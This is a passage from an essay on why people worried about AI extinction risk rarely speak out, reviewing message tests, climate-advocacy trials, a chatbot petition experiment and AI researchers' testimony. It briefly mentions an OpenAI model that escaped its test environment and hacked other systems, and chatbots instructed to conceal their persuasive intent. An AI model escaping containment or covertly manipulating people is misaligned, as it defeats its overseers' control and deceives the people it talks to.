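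The paper describes applying these ideas to AI as "inferential" and acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for doing so. One of the best-known findings of the theory behind mortality avoidance has failed to replicate. In a 1994 experiment, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who wrote about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 4* (2022) with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that some laboratories had recruited too few people, and that the effect reappeared in some of the data when they excluded those laboratories. The failure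 doesn't refute the theory, which makes many other predictions, but the theory is now a weak basis for advice to campaigners.

Seismic's own evidence also fits the explanation badly. Public interest in AI regulation jumped when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots, and focus groups discussing children's safety kept returning to the deaths of two teenagers. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, which don't mention death. If people avoid only the thought of their own death, that would explain why the focus groups discussed the teenagers, but not why the weapons messages did better, since those weapons threaten the reader too.

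The paper also discusses an awkward historical case. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, raised public concern. The authors explain that nuclear war was not remote from audiences' experience, because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a reasonable point in favour of the self-reference effect, but by making it the authors also concede that people can become more politically active after watching millions die on screen and understanding that they could be next.

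Self-reference is also an imperfect explanation. Respondents aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though few of them will lose a job to AI. Non-parents ranked the message about children second. These people seem to be thinking of someone else, which fits Social Change Lab's finding about concern for others better than it fits a theory about the self. This is encouraging for anyone who feels they lack standing because AI isn't going to harm them personally.

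The larger problem is that all three explanations concern people who never become worried. People who dismiss the danger, underestimate its speed or find it too abstract to think about have no worry to voice. Dana has thought about the danger, finds it plausible and is afraid, so her silence needs a different explanation. That explanation is hard to find with a test that mixes worried and unworried people.

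### Fear, hope and party politics

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection that talking about extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did throughout.

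The warnings raised concern, which counts against the idea that people reflexively dismiss warnings of extinction. This is consistent with the two tests in which extinction came last, because participants in those tests were asked about acting. A message can worry people more without making them more likely to write a letter, which is a small example of the concern-action gap.

A study of fear and hope posted on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closer to the question of confidence. In it, hope raised people's belief that regulation works. But Dana could be certain that a good law would make AI safer and still doubt that a campaign can win one (collective efficacy) or that she can usefully contribute (self-efficacy).

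The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tries to give people a sense of influence over AI by changing how they picture it. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends stressing that humans design, operate and apply AI, so that the public can see "how people can influence AI, not just be subject to it". The research included a survey experiment and six group discussions with 36 people in total. According to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% of participants who read definitions of AI said their understanding of it had changed. The two best definitions taught people that AI detects patterns in data, and made them less inclined to think of it as sentient or conscious.

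Understanding AI better is useful, but it isn't the same as feeling able to influence it. The advice also conflicts somewhat with the case for existential risk, because campaigners who warn of extinction want people to see that AI might one day act against its makers' wishes, while FrameWorks wants them to see the humans behind it. Campaigners can combine the two messages by saying that a few identifiable people are choosing to build something they may not be able to control. That version also gives Dana someone to be angry with, but nobody seems to have tested it against the usual warning.

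Battiston and colleagues (2026) found that politicising AI lowered mobilisation in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States. They ran it in late 2024, and until then parties had mostly avoided taking strong positions on automation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls for AI to become an issue that decides elections, but also warns that if one party adopts the cause, the other will turn against it, as happened with climate change in America. The experiment suggests that this fear is reasonable.

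A 2026 survey at a Harvard event is weaker evidence than any of these experiments because it compared people's answers before and after the event, without random assignment. People who choose to attend such an event are already unusually interested in the subject, and when asked the same questions again, they can guess which answers the organisers want. Without a comparison group, there is no way to separate the effect of the event from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

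### A change of topic can remove several obstacles at once

None of these tests had responsibility, confidence or standing as its main outcome. Some came close:

| Test | Main outcome | Closest it came to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act, and signatures on a petition | Concern for people one feels responsible for |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Choice of the most and least compelling message | Focus groups who saw retraining as their own job |
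| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about different harms | None |
| Fear-and-hope study | Responses to fear and hope | Belief that regulation works |
| FrameWorks Institute | Understanding of AI | Seeing AI as less sentient |

People can feel responsible for someone without thinking it is up to them to write to Congress. A mother may feel wholly responsible for her son and still assume that other parents will write about chatbots.

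The tests therefore show which topics move people, but not which obstacle, if any, those topics removed. Data centres are an example. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures against a proposed data centre and stopped the project. Over 800 community groups in 49 American states are fighting similar plans. The essay treats this contrast as Social Change Lab's finding "written in behaviour".

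The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a march takes most of a day. But even a fair comparison would mix several factors. A resident who objects to a data centre has obvious standing because she lives there and pays the electricity bill. She can't assume that millions of others will deal with it, because only her town is affected. Nobody will think her concerns come from films. She also knows which council will make the decision and when it meets, and a few hundred neighbours who object may well be enough to win.

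A campaign against extinction has none of these advantages, and the lack of any of them could explain its poor results. If the main problem is embarrassment, campaigners could find a more respectable way to raise extinction. If it is hopelessness, they could give people a vote that they might win. They would need to change the subject only if the subject itself were the problem.

To find out, researchers would have to keep the topic the same. For example, they could show everyone the same warning about extinction, tell a random half that nobody in their district has written yet, and compare how many people in each half sign a petition. Researchers running the existing trials could also easily have asked readers whether they felt responsible, competent and entitled to speak, although the answers alone wouldn't prove that a change in confidence caused a change in behaviour.

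### The dispute over leading with extinction

Both sides of the argument about extinction mostly want governments to control dangerous AI. Those who prefer to talk about everyday harms think that public anger about one harm can produce rules that also help with others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives the example of suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and these might later help to prevent a catastrophe. The essay on the poor results of extinction messages gives a similar example from Britain. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died and her father spoke out about what Instagram had shown her, attention moved from harmful posts to the design of the platform. The Online Safety Act followed, and it now covers many more harms than the one that inspired it.

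Both sources acknowledge that this might not work for AI. Public pressure could stop at age limits for chatbots. The essay's author calls the overlap between everyday rules and the control of the most powerful systems the least proven part of the argument. In 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots and another that requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This shows that the two kinds of regulation can advance together, but because both laws passed in the same session, it isn't evidence that the first led to the second.

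Campaigners who keep extinction at the centre can reply that indirect campaigns lead to the wrong policies. Audits and incident reports would satisfy somebody who thinks developers can make superintelligence safe if others check their work, but ControlAI wants a prohibition, and it is hard to see how a campaign about electricity bills would lead to one. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends partly on which policies would prevent a catastrophe, and message tests can't show that.

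Another reply is that campaigners have barely tried. In a post arguing for more public outreach, Noah Wilson says that people who care about extinction risk have to create media coverage of it themselves. He cites a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which American adults thought extinction from AI within 50 years was possible but generally expected AI to do more good than harm. He takes this as a sign that the field has neglected outreach. Public opinion of AI has since become much more negative, so he may have been right that it could change, although the events of 2026 probably did more to change it than any campaign.

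Which message works may also depend on the audience. Even the essay against leading with extinction acknowledges that ControlAI's three-person team used that message to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A member of parliament who hears the argument in a private meeting has time to ask questions, already has standing to speak on any subject, and can see which colleagues have signed. The parliamentarians' response is weak evidence of how a bookkeeper would react to an advertisement, but it shows that the subject doesn't repel everyone.

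Average results can also mislead a group that needs a few committed volunteers more than many mild supporters. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 20 people in 100 to sign a petition and nobody to do more, while a message about extinction persuades only five to sign, one of whom then volunteers every Saturday for a year. The first message would easily win either of the tests above, but a small protest group might sensibly prefer the second. The trials don't show whether messages about extinction produce volunteers like this, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says that its own authors were recruited this way.

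Some campaigners may be able to raise both current problems and catastrophe in one message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and mentions catastrophe only at the end.

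Engagious didn't assign anyone at random, and a focus group's approval doesn't show that this order mattered. The order does make intuitive sense, because by the time Dana reaches the frightening part, she has already agreed with several ordinary complaints, and a real break-in has made the rest sound less like a film. It would also give her an easier way to begin a conversation at lunch. Researchers could test whether the order matters by giving half of their participants the same paragraphs with catastrophe first, then asking everyone to sign the same petition.

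## Trials of messages that ask hesitant people to act

The tests of AI messages mostly varied the harm that people read about. Other researchers have kept the cause the same and varied how they asked people to act, by trying to raise their confidence, correct their beliefs about others or make them feel responsible. Most of these trials are about climate change. None is about the risks of advanced AI, and the closest is about a British petition against facial recognition.

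### Seventeen messages about the climate

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (2026), Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues tested 17 messages on 31,324 American adults. A megastudy tests many ideas on the same outcomes so that researchers can compare them directly. Behavioural scientists and practitioners sent in 60 proposals, and a panel scored the best of them without knowing who had written them. Each message took about five minutes, and a control group watched a video about tying knots. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* found that mixed emotions worked best, and it appears to use the same participants.

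Several messages addressed obstacles that Dana might recognise. One told people that climate campaigns had won before, and that taking part would make them happier and bring them friends. Another was meant to create shared guilt by pointing out how much carbon dioxide Americans have emitted. In a third, by contrast, a scientist explained that the oil company BP had popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint to shift blame onto ordinary people, and that they would do better to organise. Other messages appealed to patriotism, health, or the purity of America's national parks.

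The researchers then measured three kinds of advocacy:

- Public advocacy meant signing up for newsletters, sharing a video, and committing to talk about climate change or join a march.
- Political advocacy meant signing a petition, writing to a representative and committing to support candidates who would act.
- Financial advocacy meant donating part of a $10 bonus and committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels.

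The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores within each category. The message about success and good feelings raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. The message about purity raised financial advocacy by 6 points. Neither the guilt message nor a message about the side benefits of climate action, such as new jobs and cleaner air, had a detectable effect on any of these kinds of advocacy.

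Everything in the public category was a promise or a participant's own report. A ten-point difference in an average like this doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred acted. In the control group, 65% committed to attending climate marches. The same share of Americans would be well over 150 million people, so many participants probably didn't follow through. The winning message had also said that sharing videos, writing letters, donating and marching all work, and had responded "Wrong!" to some participants who disagreed. The researchers then offered participants those same actions, so some people probably gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

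Letters and donations are better evidence because the researchers delivered the letters and paid out some of the donations. The patriotic message increased letter writing the most. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which means the share of people who wrote one rose from 41% in the control group to about 47%. The purity message increased donations by about 70 cents out of the $10.

The 41% is more surprising than the increase, because these people had just watched a video about knots and nobody had selected them for caring about the climate. But they had a text box in front of them, the researchers worked out who represented them, and the letter was sent without their name unless they typed it in. A few words expressing any opinion counted, even a dismissive one, and the participants were paid for their time. Even so, fewer than one in a thousand worried Americans have written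 to Congress through ControlAI, and a gap that wide suggests that an easy, direct request matters far more than the message that comes before it.

The researchers also randomized the order of the requests, and participants did steadily less as the survey went on. So a campaign that wants letters should ask for them before asking for donations or shares.

### How firm and how lasting the effects are

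More people dropped out of some groups than others. A tedious or irritating message can drive away reluctant people, and it then looks more effective than it is because the keen ones remain. In the study's supplement, Goldwert and Vlasceanu calculate how far the results could shift under the most and least favourable assumptions about who left. The winning message's effect on public advocacy stays positive, between 1 and 15 points, but its effect on political advocacy could range from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 12. The main paper describes this message as robust to dropout, which is true for public advocacy but overstated for political advocacy, the category that includes letters.

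Two weeks later the researchers invited everyone back, and about a quarter returned. The researchers found no difference between any message and the control. Goldwert and colleagues attribute this to the small number who returned, and the follow-up could have missed a modest lasting effect. But with about 450 people still in each group, it would probably have detected the 10-point effect on public advocacy if that effect had lasted in full, so at least some of it had likely worn off. The team plans to follow participants for several years, according to Stanford's *How to motivate collective action on climate*.

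An effect that fades within two weeks may be enough for a campaign that asks people to send one email today, but it would do little to persuade Dana to come to a meeting next month.

### Confidence and good feelings work better together

The winning message combined two ideas, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment with 1,986 people to separate them. Some participants read only that climate action works (efficacy), and others only about the friendships and happiness it brings. Two groups read both messages, one with a writing exercise and one without, and the last group watched the knots again.

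Neither part alone detectably increased people's intention to join a climate march. Together they raised it by 8.5 points without the writing exercise and 7.3 points with it. Willingness to share a video also rose in both combined groups. The efficacy part alone raised the intention to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels by 4.3 points, while the combination raised it by 7.7.

One possible explanation is that a march means spending an afternoon among strangers, which people may not want to do even if they believe marches work. Moving money is private and dull, so a person who thinks it will help has less reason to want company. This is a guess, since the experiment measured only intentions and had about 400 people in each group. Still, the experiment suggests that telling Dana her email will count may be more useful than telling her a protest will, unless she also expects to enjoy the protest.

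### Telling people that others agree

The winning message also addressed the fear of being in a minority. Participants read that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, that many people assume only 60% do, and that this mistake keeps people quiet. The message said that sharing a video would therefore help break the silence. The passage's own contribution to the message's success is unknown, because everyone who read it also read the rest.

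Another of the 17 messages relied more heavily on correcting such mistakes. Participants guessed what share of Americans worried about climate change and what share talked about it with family and friends, then saw the real figures. They then read about how individual actions can spread. In the supplement's tables, this message raised public advocacy by about 6 points and political advocacy by about 4, though both effects could be zero under the least favourable assumptions about dropouts. A message that 57% of Americans were angry about inaction, and that the number was growing, had slightly larger effects of about 7 and 6 points, which could also be zero under those assumptions.

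These results look more encouraging than those of the 11-country experiment, in which figures about other people's beliefs barely changed anyone's willingness to speak. The American messages lasted about five minutes and included a good deal besides the figures, so the extra material may explain the difference.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, reports a cleaner trial on a very different subject. They studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom privately thought women should be free to work outside the home and underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half what the other men in their session had said about this. About 32% of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Months later, their wives were also more likely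 to have applied for a job.

The men in the Saudi study learned what their own neighbours thought, and those neighbours' disapproval could hurt them. Dana can't learn from a national poll what the people she eats lunch with think. If the Saudi result carries over at all, it supports campaigns that find out what people in one workplace, church or town think about AI and then tell those people the results.

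### Telling people to act or asking them politely

*Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) tested adverts for Extinction Rebellion, the British climate protest group, on more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Each person saw one randomly chosen advert in the week before a local talk. Some adverts politely invited people to register their interest, while others urged them to act, using the group's usual phrase, "don't stand by idly". The pictures showed flooding, a protest, or a diverse group of people.

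Focus groups said before the trial that they preferred polite requests, but exhortations got more clicks on Facebook, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media to increase public engagement* (2026). Pictures of floods got more clicks than pictures of protests, and the picture meant to look welcoming did poorly. Exhortation with a flood picture did best. People in a focus group may describe how they would like to be treated, which can differ from what catches their attention on a phone. Campaigners who test AI messages by asking people which one they like face the same problem.

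Clicking takes almost no effort. In an interview about the trial, Shreedhar (2026) acknowledges that the team couldn't measure who turned up. Glessmer (2026) points out on her blog that some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm their prejudices. Nobody on Facebook could see them click, so the trial provides little evidence about the fear of looking foolish.

In the trial, asking nicely did less well than telling. Shreedhar writes in a summary for LSE that "Asking nicely backfires", but the trial can't show that polite adverts left people less interested than no advert would have, because everyone in the comparison saw an advert.

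She thinks the tone has to suit the situation, because a gentle request beside a picture of a flood suggests that the emergency can't be serious. This sounds plausible, and it would explain why so many warnings about AI fail when they end by asking people to "consider" signing something. But AI has no equivalent of the flood. Of the three cities, Cardiff had the weakest response although it faces a higher risk of flooding, and Shreedhar thinks people react only to a danger they know about and connect with the cause. An urgent message about AI may therefore work only on people who already see the emergency, as Dana does, so she is a better target for it than most of her neighbours.

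### Chatbots that ask for signatures

The strongest evidence about real petition signatures comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots try to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty, the welfare of pigs and facial recognition. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked the button to sign.

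In the first study, in September 2025, the persuasive chats raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, they raised it by 19.7. The second study also compared eight strategies, some of which match the obstacles to speaking about AI:

- **Impact information** gave evidence that a single person's action has measurable results, which addresses the feeling that one more name is pointless.
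- **Implementation intentions** are plans in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Dana might decide that when she finishes her coffee tomorrow, she will open the contact form.
- **Identity labels** encouraged people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values. This is the nearest that any of these trials came to psychological standing.
- **Issue information** gave facts about the cause itself.

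The other strategies used emotion, imagined regret, a ladder of growing commitments, and a free choice among all the methods. The free choice did best, at 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitments at 20.6. Impact information and identity labels fell between commitments and issue information, which came last at 16.2.

All eight strategies worked, and most of the differences between them are too small to guide a campaign. With around 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. Participants could sign on the spot, so planning might also help more outside the experiment, where people have to remember to act later.

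The setting may partly explain the size of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversation, and they note that it may be hard to get many people to engage like this outside a paid survey. They also told the chatbots to hide that they were trying to persuade, which a group campaigning for honesty about AI could hardly do, and explained this to participants afterwards.

### Why a change of opinion is a poor guide

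The same experiment measured how much each chat changed support for the petition. In the first study, fact-filled chats raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chats using other approaches. But the factual chats raised signing by 12 points and the others by 13. A campaign that chose between them by measuring only opinions would have picked the factual chats and expected nearly three times the effect, but collected about the same number of signatures.

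In the second study, the factual approach changed opinions the most and got the fewest signatures. Effects on opinion were only weakly correlated with effects on signing, at 0.18 across all eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first study. With so few strategies and versions to compare, the true correlations could still be fairly strong in either direction. The result for the factual approach is more convincing because it appeared in both studies.

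The chats changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already had. This difference may be the explanation. Dana is in the second group. She already believes AI is dangerous, so a message can hardly make her more worried. Even if it got her to write, a test that measures worry would show no effect. A message that moved her sceptical neighbour from "nonsense" to "perhaps" would score highly on the same test, although he still wouldn't write to anyone.

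This weakens much of the evidence about AI messages, since most tests measured concern, understanding or preference, which don't show who will send an email. Those outcomes still matter for other purposes, because politicians read polls and sceptics who change their minds may vote differently years later.

### Matching remedies to obstacles

The effects below are in percentage points. The signature figures come from chatbot conversations, and the climate message figures are averages across several actions, so the two sets aren't comparable.

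| Obstacle | Remedy | Issue | Effect | Behaviour or intention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that campaigns succeed | Past successes plus the pleasures of taking part | Climate, US | +10 public, +6 political | Mostly promises and self-reports; real letters are part of the political figure |
| Doubt that one person matters | Impact information | Eight UK petitions | Between +16.2 and +20.6 | Real signatures |
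| Not knowing when or how to act | Implementation intentions | UK petitions | +21.2 | Real signatures |
| Not seeing oneself as someone who acts | Identity labels | UK petitions | Between +16.2 and +20.6 | Real signatures |
| Belief that few others agree | Correct people's guesses, then explain how actions spread | Climate, US | About +6 public, +4 political | Mixed, as in the first row |
| Belief that few others agree | Reveal what nearby men think | Women's work, Saudi Arabia | About +9 | Real sign-ups |
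| Too little felt responsibility | Shared guilt | Climate, US | None detected | Mixed |
| Blaming oneself instead of organising | Move the blame to companies and urge people to organise | Climate, US | About +4 public, +4 political | Mixed |
| Standing by | Exhort people instead of asking | Climate, UK | More clicks | Clicks on an advert |
| Feeling unqualified | Ask for a judgement of values | Apparently untested | Unknown | Neither |

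The obstacle in the last row seems the most specific to AI. People who speak out about AI may expect technical questions, whereas someone can sign a petition about pigs without expecting to be asked about veterinary science.

### Rewriting an invitation

Here is an invented email of a familiar kind:

> Superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and leading experts say we may have only a few years. Thousands of people have already spoken out. Your voice can stop this. If you have time, please consider contacting your representative.

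It asks Dana to accept a forecast, suggests that others are dealing with the problem, promises far too much and ends with a shrug. A version that draws on the trials might read:

> Write to Representative Lee about AI before you close this page. Three sentences are enough. If you want safety rules for AI, most Americans agree with you. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted them even if the rules slowed development. You don't need to explain how AI works. Say whether you think a company has the right to endanger other people without asking them, and who should decide. One email won't pass a law, but it will show the office that someone in the district cares about this.

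Some of these changes have better support than others:

| Change | Support |
|---|---|
| Tells her to write instead of asking her to consider it | Trial, but on climate adverts and clicks |
| Makes one request and puts it first | Trial: in the climate megastudy, people did less as requests went on |
| Says when to do it | Trial, on UK petitions, though other strategies did about as well |
| Says what others think | Partial: it worked in Saudi Arabia and inside longer climate messages, but a bare figure did little in the 11-country experiment |
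| Asks about values and makes no technical claim | Inference from studies of people who feared seeming incompetent |
| Promises less | Inference, and it goes against the trials, where the winning message promised a lot |

Replacing "thousands have already spoken out" with "80% wanted them" is also partly based on inference. The new wording doesn't imply that others have already done the job, but no trial has compared the two wordings for AI.

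The suggestion to leave out extinction is based on message tests in which it came last, but campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence may reasonably refuse to do so. They could keep the rest of the message and add that some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone. Dana can repeat that without having to defend the theory behind it, because it is a claim about what experts have said.

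### Guilt, pressure and exaggerated promises

In the megastudy, the guilt message did about as well as an unrelated video about knots, so there is no sign there that guilt drives people away, as campaigners often worry it does. But that message was about Americans' collective blame for emissions that most of them had never thought about. None of these trials tested the much more personal charge "You know about this and you have done nothing." Guilt about AI would nearly always take that form, because someone like a bookkeeper hasn't built any dangerous systems and could feel guilty only about staying silent.

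Pressuring people to act can do harm that counting clicks doesn't measure. Suppose that, of every thousand people who see an advert saying "don't stand by idly", five click and a hundred others are annoyed, while a polite advert gets three clicks and annoys nobody. The first advert gets more clicks, but whether it is better for the campaign depends on what the hundred annoyed people do next. The Extinction Rebellion trial didn't track what annoyed people did afterwards. Pressure also seems riskier for people who already feel too much responsibility.

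Messages meant to prompt action sometimes reduce it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested climate messages in 63 countries. None increased tree planting, the outcome that took the most effort, and several reduced it. Some of the same messages did increase easier actions, such as sharing information online.

The effect of exaggerating what action can achieve is harder to judge because the message that performed best contained exaggerations. It described the power of a marching crowd as "inexhaustible" and invited people to imagine "unbreakable friendships". It also credited the young climate activists of the Sunrise Movement with advancing climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Congress cut back many of that law's clean-energy subsidies in 2025, so a reader who follows the news might now draw the opposite lesson.

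The researchers measured people's responses straight after the promises, too early to capture any disappointment. If an email assures Dana that her voice can stop superintelligence, and she writes but gets back a form letter thanking her for her interest in technology, she may decide that writing is useless and ignore the next request. An honest message might persuade fewer people to write at first but more to write again. To find out, a campaign would have to keep in touch with the people who wrote and count how many write again.

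## Testimony from AI researchers and company staff

Several eminent AI researchers have explained why they didn't speak freely about their worries, or why it took them so long. People who have spent decades building AI can't easily say they lack the standing to comment, so these accounts suggest that lack of expertise may not be the main reason worried people keep quiet. The accounts all concern AI, but they come from people who eventually spoke. Researchers who are still silent may have other reasons, which they don't discuss in interviews.

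A researcher can know a great deal about building neural networks but little about their dangers, and feel as unprepared as Dana when someone asks how a neural network could kill anybody. Yoshua Bengio said in autumn 2023 that most machine learning researchers were still uncomfortable with the question of extinction, partly because the risk seems unreal until one has read about it. He told the journalist Garrison Lovely in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* that five or ten years earlier he might have answered that researchers would simply build AI to do what people wanted.

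### Bengio and the value of his own work

Bengio gives his fullest account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of a career that began in 1986, he thought AI was too far from human abilities to be dangerous. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but didn't absorb what it meant for his career, and he kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way".

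When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. He now thought, with 90% confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years.

Yoshua Bengio describes how hard it was to accept that AI might be catastrophic, because he also had to accept that he had helped bring the catastrophe closer. Most people want to think their work does some good. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compares the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you were building a bomb.

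Dana has built nothing, so she doesn't have this problem. Complicity also affected Bengio at an earlier stage, by helping him avoid becoming worried, while Dana is already worried and still silent. Once Bengio did become worried, in the winter and spring of 2023, he went public within months. His story mostly explains why a person might not worry, rather than why a worried person does nothing.

Bengio's earlier calm also has a more respectable explanation. If human-level AI is a century away, there is little to warn anyone about, and it is hard to design safeguards for machines that nobody has invented. David Krueger, whose master's degree Bengio supervised, had been very concerned about the risk for years, but Bengio told Lovely that he didn't pay much attention because the danger seemed so distant. He was probably both avoiding an uncomfortable thought and relying on a forecast he later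 abandoned, and he may not be able to tell how much each mattered. People who change their minds often look for hidden motives behind their old view but credit their new one to good reasons. Bengio acknowledges that biases probably still affect his own thinking.

Journalists can simplify these stories too. The BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He replied that he had never said so and had described the situation as emotionally challenging for people inside the field.

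Bengio's eminence helped him speak out once he was worried. In Live Science's *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, he says he feels a duty to speak because his scientific reputation gives his voice some impact. This is the opposite of diffusion of responsibility, since a famous scientist can't easily assume that someone else will do the job equally well, but very few people are in that position.

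Scientific training can also make speaking harder. Bengio points out that AI researchers are used to running controlled experiments before they draw conclusions, which nobody can do with human extinction. He recalls that in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard both wanted to be cautious about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi, who put the chance at 10%, thought it meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and preparing for it. A researcher with Fermi's instincts could privately give AI a 10% chance of causing a disaster and still feel it would be unscientific to say so. Dana has no reputation for rigour to protect, so she may find it easier to say, "I don't know, but this worries me."

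### Clune and the judgment of other experts

Jeff Clune is a computer science professor at the University of British Columbia who used to manage research at OpenAI, according to the Vector Institute's *Jeff Clune*. He has said that admitting worry was once almost dangerous for a career, which suggests that the obstacle to speaking out was reputation. Researchers depend on each other for jobs, publications and grants. A young researcher who strikes senior colleagues as a crank may never get a permanent post, while someone outside the field who says something silly about AI at lunch risks only an awkward afternoon.

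If Clune is right, expertise can make the fear of looking foolish worse, because the onlookers are also experts and have power over the speaker's future. But PauseAI quotes him in a single sentence and gives no example of anyone whose career suffered, and his use of the past tense suggests that things had improved.

An AI researcher's essay in New Scientist, *Facing ai extinction* (2023), supports him in general terms. After ten years in the field, the writer had concluded that the main reasons more experts weren't speaking up were cultural and historical. By 2012, AI had been through several cycles of failed hype. Researchers embarrassed by their field's earlier grand predictions had reason to disapprove of new ones.

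The same writer had once assumed that other researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction. Dana assumes this about experts, but the writer was inside the field and assumed it about colleagues. People in the smoke experiment also seem to have assumed that others were calm because they knew there was no danger.

### Hinton and his employer

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from a senior role at Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, as Lovely (2024) reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*. When the New York Times implied that he had left to criticise Google, Hinton publicly corrected it. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly.

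Hinton describes feeling a duty to his employer, not being silenced by it, and he ended that duty by leaving. This worked for a 75-year-old who was ready to retire, but a 30-year-old with a mortgage could much less easily afford to quit.

He also told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse, that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, except that it concerns building AI. The same excuse can justify both taking part in something harmful and staying out of something useful.

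Hinton, one of the world's most cited scientists, spoke up without a firm forecast. "I'm just sounding the alarm," he said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, adding that nobody really knew what would happen. People who think they must understand everything about AI before writing to their representative hold themselves to a stricter standard than he did.

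### What researchers believe in private

Some researchers don't warn about extinction because it doesn't worry them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, called such fears vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said in a debate that if AI is dangerous, "we won't build it". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, told Lovely that human understanding could go on "without meat humans". A researcher's silence is therefore evidence of an obstacle to speaking out only if the researcher is worried.

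Surveys suggest that many AI researchers are worried about AI risk. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Only about one in six of the invited researchers responded, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

Bengio, by contrast, guessed that about 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk, and that perhaps 5% did by autumn 2023. He laughed as he gave these figures, which weren't meant to be precise. But if they are even roughly right, many researchers would assign a considerable probability to disaster in surveys and then give it no further thought. The concern-action gap may therefore be almost as wide among experts as among the public.

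A survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues came close to testing for pluralistic ignorance. In May and June 2022, they asked 480 people whether they agreed with statements about their field and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. Of the respondents, 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 58% thought researchers should prioritize understanding AI with broadly human-level abilities.

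The worst misjudgments that Michael and colleagues highlighted concerned technical matters. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, when only 17% did. If researchers who read each other's papers and meet at the same conferences can so badly misjudge opinion on something they argue about constantly, they could easily misjudge it on a subject they avoid. But this is an inference, and the survey is dated, since it took place months before ChatGPT appeared.

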